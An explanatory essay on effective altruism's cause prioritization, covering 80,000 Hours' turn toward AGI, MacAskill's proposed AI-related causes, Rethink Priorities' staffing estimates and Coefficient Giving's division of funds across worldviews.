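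One reader asked why AI risk should count as longtermist. The reader said many effective altruists expect the danger within ten years, which is reason enough to worry without considering people born a century from now. The survey team replied that it had not classified any individual cause as longtermist. But it noted that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist group and were more likely to agree that the long-term future is the most important consideration.

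The division of resources doesn't settle the matter, because that group explicitly included global catastrophic risks. Someone who feared a disaster in the next decade would have chosen it whatever they thought about the far future. The link with longtermist beliefs is better evidence, but it shows only that the two views often go together. A person can care about AI safety for the sake of people already alive, though how far above other causes they rank it may depend on how much weight they give to future generations.

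### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 while continuing to cover many others. In March 2025, it announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025) that it would focus new efforts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) explains that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, while laws and norms could still be influenced. 80,000 Hours would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected.

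80,000 Hours also began to treat AI as more than one problem. For years its main article on AI had dealt mostly with systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In June 2025, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added a separate entry near the top for "AI-enabled power grabs", in which a small group of people uses AI to gain and keep extraordinary power. The organization thought power grabs might need additional workers even more than the risk of AI itself taking over, partly because so few people were working on them.

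In its strategy of May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it chooses causes by how much good it can do and would change its focus if another problem became more pressing. It still uses the three factors to make its case for AI, arguing that the stakes could include human extinction, that only a few thousand people work on the problem, and that the institutions that will govern AI are still forming.

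Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) went further, announcing that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager, who made the decision, said that AI had advanced faster than expected since Claude Opus 4.5 and that transformative AI was "quite plausible" within five years. The board would keep listing junior jobs in those fields, mainly because they teach skills that people could later use in AI work.

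The manager conceded that work outside AI "remains much more tractable", but judged that AI's greater urgency and importance outweighed this. That is possible because the three factors multiply, but the announcement gave no figures with which to check the judgement. It also argued that the most important intervention for human health and animal welfare is to make the AI transition go well. If that is right, a donor who cares only about people and animals alive today could prioritise AI without accepting longtermism.

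### One cause or many?

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, wants the movement to spread its attention over many more AI problems. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), he listed the movement's current causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and "meta" work. He then offered an illustrative list of sixteen causes that included those five.

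Most of the additions concern AI. They include the character AI systems should have, their welfare, their economic and political rights, their power to persuade people, and their use in coups. Another is "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of society. Open Philanthropy had already mentioned the legal and moral standing of AI agents in a 2015 report, among the concerns it had not examined closely.

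MacAskill thinks these problems are together at least as important as technical alignment and biological risks, and much more neglected. Technical safety researchers can now join established fellowships and earn very high salaries, while many of the new areas offer almost no way to enter them. He also thinks treating "AI" as a cause area confuses people. He sees it as a set of predictions about the world with implications for most causes, including global development, where people could work on ensuring that the poor benefit from AI.

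This explains why AI doesn't fit neatly into a list of causes, though MacAskill himself keeps AI safety as one item on his list and adds others. One reader of his essay proposed a shorter list of poverty, animals, AI takeover and the governance of a world with AGI.

MacAskill's main caveat is that the new areas can't yet absorb many people, because they lack the organisations and training programmes that make a field easy to enter. He expects most people to follow other careers for now and perhaps switch later, and compares the situation to work on AI takeover in about 2014. One reader agreed that the areas were important but argued that, with little mentorship or feedback, newcomers could easily achieve nothing or steer a young field in a bad direction. The reader added that a thoughtful person might do more good in ordinary AI safety work.

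The philosopher Toby Ord used an example to show why the new areas can matter even if an AI takeover is very likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance of takeover and, if people avoid it, a 90% chance that they waste most of the future's value. The chance of a good outcome is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10%, but halving both risks would raise it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%.

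MacAskill agreed, but noted that the result depends on the numbers. If the chance of takeover is 90% and other problems would remove only half of the remaining value, eliminating the takeover risk raises the expected value of the future from 5% to 50% of its potential, while halving both problems raises it to 41%. He still favoured working on both, since halving two risks is probably easier than eliminating one.

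Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, suggested that some of these problems may require answers to philosophical questions, such as the nature of consciousness, that people can't settle in time unless AI development pauses for decades. He worried that a movement whose members have built careers on solving the problems sooner might make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill also favours slowing AI down, but thinks even a short delay could be valuable and that people can make progress without one.

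Other replies questioned how new or neglected the areas are. AI ethicists outside effective altruism already work on some of them, and several organisations work to protect democracy, though they don't focus specifically on AI. Another reader said that many of MacAskill's proposed causes already had at least a few people working on them under the name "AI safety".

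## Dividing money and people by cause, and the charge of silos

A movement with a list of causes has to decide how much effort to put into comparing them and how much into finding good projects within each one. *Doing Prioritization Better* (Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, 2025) distinguishes cause prioritization, which ranks whole causes, from two ways of ranking interventions. Within-cause prioritization ranks interventions that serve the same cause, such as malaria nets and malaria vaccines. Cross-cause prioritization ranks interventions from any cause, so it might compare malaria nets with a campaign for better conditions on chicken farms.

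Someone who wants each dollar to do as much good as possible ultimately has to compare causes with each other. Critics say that effective altruists rarely do so and work in silos instead.

### Where the research effort goes

The team at Rethink Priorities estimated that in early 2025 ten organisations had the equivalent of 198.1 full-time staff ranking work within causes (about 89%), 19.5 ranking the causes themselves (9%) and 3.95 ranking work across causes (2%). It concluded that the movement "may well be radically misallocating its prioritization efforts".

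The figures are rough, since the team took them mostly from public staff lists and brief conversations. It also counted generously, including about 45 grantmakers among the 59 people it placed within causes at Open Philanthropy. It included all 32 full-time equivalents at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies security threats from AI, though much of that research probably doesn't rank interventions. But leaving out the grantmakers and the Centre's staff only lowers the within-cause share to about 84%.

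A bigger weakness is that 15.8 of the 19.5 staff who ranked causes worked at the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford. Its philosophers and economists mostly studied underlying questions, such as how to act under moral uncertainty, and seldom compared causes by name. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. If nothing else had changed, the other nine organisations would have had fewer than four people ranking causes, and the within-cause share would have risen to 96%. Some of the institute's research will continue elsewhere. The count also leaves out individuals' informal thinking, which the team suspects makes up most cause prioritization.

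The result also depends on how broadly Rethink Priorities defined causes. It used three: global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. GiveWell has a team that works across areas of global health, and Rethink Priorities counted all of that team's work as within-cause. With narrower causes, some of it would have counted as cross-cause prioritization. Even so, few people on this list were comparing help for poor people, help for animals and protection from extinction.

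A commenter on *Doing Prioritization Better* replied that within-cause research in effective altruism still serves the larger aim, because GiveWell chose global health after other common charitable causes, such as education, looked less promising. This is a fair account of how the movement chose its causes, but it doesn't show whether enough people are still checking that choice.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

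Coefficient Giving matters more than any other organisation here because of its size. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

Coefficient Giving still chooses causes first and then looks for the best grants within them, much as GiveWell planned to. According to its *Strategic Cause Selection*, it may make exploratory grants before committing to a cause, and it will stay out of some areas if it can't find the right person to lead a fund.

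When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it turned its programme areas into funds through which other donors can support a single cause. Coefficient accepts in its forum post *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the resulting split of money between funds may differ from the one it would consider best.

The largest divisions follow what Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* calls worldviews, sets of assumptions about what matters morally and how change happens. There are four:

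- Global health and wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk, which aims to prevent unlikely but extremely harmful events.
- Scientific and technological progress, which aims for improvements that build on each other.
- An animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern to other species.

Coefficient divides money between worldviews according to how credible it finds each one, without converting all their results into a single measure. It sometimes uses a common measure within a worldview, as when its global health and wellbeing staff try to compare faster economic growth, a new vaccine and lower lead exposure. Nobody can directly observe success in reducing the risk of a catastrophe caused by bioterrorism, so there its staff rely more on intermediate goals and their own judgement.

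Berger writes in the letter that Coefficient has tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". The idea is that an extra dollar should do about as much good in any fund, and if it doesn't, money should move to the fund where it would do more. So Coefficient makes more comparisons between causes than its list of funds suggests, though Berger says it still faces zero-sum choices between funds and between worldviews.

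The way Coefficient draws its boundaries affects whole fields, because a project that fits none of its funds may have few other places to apply. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Coefficient usually gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder, and it is widely thought to be the world's largest funder of work against factory farming. It also set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends.

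### What choosing the cause first can cost

Suppose two causes each contain three projects, and each dollar given to a project does the following amount of good:

| | Good done per dollar by each project | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 1, 2, 30 | 11 |
| Cause B | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

A donor who picks the cause with the higher mean return chooses B, where the best project returns 16 per dollar, and misses the project in A that returns 30. But if the projects in A return 1, 2 and 3 while those in B return 50, 60 and 70, a donor who picks the cause first loses nothing and never has to study the projects in A.

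So how much good is lost by choosing a cause first depends partly on whether returns vary more between causes or within them, and on whether the variation is similar in each cause. If the average project in one cause is ten times as good as the average project in another, and the best project in each is ten times as good as its own cause's average, the better cause still has the best project, even though returns vary widely within both. Choosing by the average goes wrong in cases like the first example, where A has one project far above the rest and B does not.

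80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions differ in effectiveness* (2023), by Benjamin Todd, estimates that the best measurable interventions within a cause area are usually about 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. Including interventions whose effects can't be measured in advance might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. People in the movement sometimes say that the best charities achieve 10,000 times as much as the worst. Todd, quoted in *We don't have evidence that the best charities are over*, responds that gaps that large can exist across all causes, but that it would be misleading to expect them within one. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had earlier given a lower estimate, guessing that charities within a field probably differ by a factor of less than about five and adding that some do net harm.

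Todd suggests in *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness* that choosing the right problem can increase a person's impact by "significantly more than 10 times". One commenter objected that his data understate how much solutions within a cause differ, because a funder can also pay for advocacy or other work that changes the way much larger sums are spent. Todd agreed that the data leave out this kind of hard-to-measure work.

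These estimates give some support to choosing the cause first, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. The figures for variation within causes come from measured results, mostly of work that helps people in the near term. The figure for variation between causes depends heavily on how much someone thinks animals and future people matter. Rethink Priorities lists a proper comparison of the two as research still needed.

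### Good projects in the wrong category

Plant argues in his thesis that comparing two causes means comparing the best available interventions for each. On this view, evaluators can safely use importance, tractability and neglectedness to rule out a problem only when these count against every solution to it, either because the problem is tiny, because other people will solve it anyway, or because nothing can solve it. Otherwise, they have to consider particular solutions, first by intuition and then with explicit estimates. Plant worries that evaluators may not know the best solution to a problem, and that once they dismiss a cause they have little reason to look at it again.

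His remedy, "cause mapping", is to list the ways of acting on a problem and then the obstacles to each. One way to reduce unhappiness caused by poverty, for example, is to improve people's material circumstances. If the obstacle is a lack of money, a donor can give to GiveWell's recommended charities. If it is government policy, the donor can support reform of international aid. The method should turn up solutions that a quick score would miss, but it takes much longer. Plant lists six kinds of action and five kinds of obstacle, which makes 30 combinations to consider for each problem.

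A reader of a summary of the thesis agreed that nobody can compare causes without some view of the interventions in them, but replied that people need to know about more than the best intervention in each. The first example above shows why. Suppose each project can use only $1 million. A donor with $1 million should choose A for its best project, as Plant's rule implies. But a donor with $3 million who has to stay within one cause would do 33 million units of good in A and 42 million in B. Funding the three best projects across both causes would do 60 million.

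The reader made a similar point about careers. The best intervention may not suit a particular person's skills, and a movement that wants to train people or build a field needs to know whether the field contains several good options. Another reader thought that Plant's rule suited someone starting a single charity better than someone building a community.

Plant remained sceptical of general rules for judging a whole problem. The first reader pointed out that Plant's own organisation, the Happier Lives Institute, had chosen to work on human wellbeing long before anyone had compared the best interventions in every field. Researchers have to decide where to look before they can find the best interventions, so some rough judgement about causes seems unavoidable. Plant's argument is better taken as a reason to treat such judgements as provisional.

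In a related criticism, Davis argues that neglectedness and tractability are properties of specific interventions, and that funders misapply them to causes. For instance, a funder might rule out wild animal welfare because no one can change whole ecosystems, and so miss smaller projects that are feasible now. Similarly, some policy changes are achievable in a particular place and time, even if changing policy is generally hard.

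He also asks what happens when a promising intervention fits none of a funder's categories. The funder can ignore it, or group it with projects it doesn't resemble, where it may displace better-studied ones. Or the funder can investigate a new cause, which is a lot of work for one project. GiveWell made an early grant to the US Cochrane Center, which was in this position. Broadly defined funds partly solve the problem, and Coefficient has one for work that cuts across several catastrophic risks.

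*The case against "EA cause areas"* focuses more on people than on grants. Its example is a hypothetical biologist with an excellent record in cancer research who is told she would do more good working on cultivated meat or pandemics, because cancer already attracts so much money and talent. Such general advice can't account for her abilities. She may achieve much more in a field she knows well, and the habit of measuring impact may be rarer and more useful there than in a field full of effective altruists.

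The post adds that a short list of approved causes limits what the movement can learn, since people often discover how useful a kind of work is only by doing it. The list also limits whom the movement can help. A charity that promotes dental hygiene in American schools will not become an AI think tank, but it might agree to evaluate its results.

One commenter replied that the main organisations already looked widely. Open Philanthropy gave $6.5 million for cancer research in 2017 and $7 million in 2021 to a centre that works to prevent suicide by pesticide. The commenter thought new causes lacked convincing arguments more than they lacked open-minded funders. The post's author agreed about the organisations but said the problem was social. The cancer researcher may still leave a conference feeling judged if everyone she meets there politely asks whether she has considered pandemics.

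Neither side had data on how often this happens. The argument is also stronger for careers than for donations, because skills are harder to transfer than money. The author partly accepted this, advising donors to prefer established causes unless they know of an exceptional opportunity elsewhere.

### Why people still work by cause

The main practical defence of causes is still specialisation, GiveWell's original reason for choosing them. *Doing Prioritization Better* adds that specialists can spot mistakes a generalist would miss and can use a common measure. Two malaria programmes, for example, can both report how many cases they prevent in similar populations. Specialised work is also easier to fund, since many donors outside effective altruism already care about a particular problem.

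Specialists can also create projects that no ranking would have included. Berger writes that for many of Coefficient's best grants, its staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect help build the organisation. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Berger chose this example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such grants succeed. But it supports GiveWell's old argument that some opportunities appear only after a funder has committed to a cause.

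The philosophical defence of dividing by cause is that results in different causes may have no common measure. Health researchers often use the disability-adjusted life year, which counts years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. But it can't be used to work out how much suffering on a chicken farm is as bad as a child's death from malaria, or how many lives saved today are worth as much as a 0.01% cut in the risk of extinction. Small changes in the answers can reverse a ranking of causes. As Coefficient points out, work against factory farming could seem vastly more cost-effective than global health programmes if animal suffering matters even a little, and worthless if it doesn't matter at all.

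Davis replies that anyone who funds one cause instead of another has already compared them, and should do so openly. He imagines one cause that gives brief aesthetic experiences to the world's richest people and another that spares millions of farm animals a lifetime of suffering. Almost everyone would say the second is better, so comparing causes must be possible.

Davis's example shows that some comparisons are possible, but this one is easy because almost any moral view leads to the same answer. Choosing between malaria nets and chicken welfare is harder because people with reasonable moral views disagree about it. Coefficient could accept the example and still deny that one scale can rank all its grants.

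Coefficient concedes that its approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It also acknowledges the case for putting everything behind the best worldview. A philanthropist who wants to help others faces no equivalent of the bankruptcy that investors diversify partly to avoid. Its practical answer is that each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a very large funder that backed only one worldview would fund weak projects there while leaving strong ones elsewhere unfunded. That argument holds even if a common scale exists, but it applies much less to small donors, who Coefficient says can sensibly focus on one area.

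These arguments support dividing money between a few broad moral outlooks. They give less reason to separate causes that fall under the same outlook. Lead poisoning and malaria, for example, both harm people's health, so researchers can compare them fairly directly.

Some people want to separate the causes further. After the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, they argued that effective altruists should put more into building separate fields, such as AI safety and biosecurity, and less into the movement itself. AI safety was becoming a mainstream concern, so it could recruit people uninterested in the rest of effective altruism. A scandal in one field would also be less likely to damage the others. If the best causes were already clear, or if an AI catastrophe might come soon, a broad search for new causes would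 be worth less.

The last of these reasons depends on the cause rankings being right, and the others have drawbacks. People who work only with specialists in their own field may find it harder to ask whether the field deserves its resources, and an organisation that raises money for one problem has little incentive to say that the problem has become less important. New problems, such as those on MacAskill's longer list, may struggle to attract anyone if most people already belong to an established field. Separate fields would also make early mistakes harder to correct, because fewer people would be willing to move when the evidence changed.
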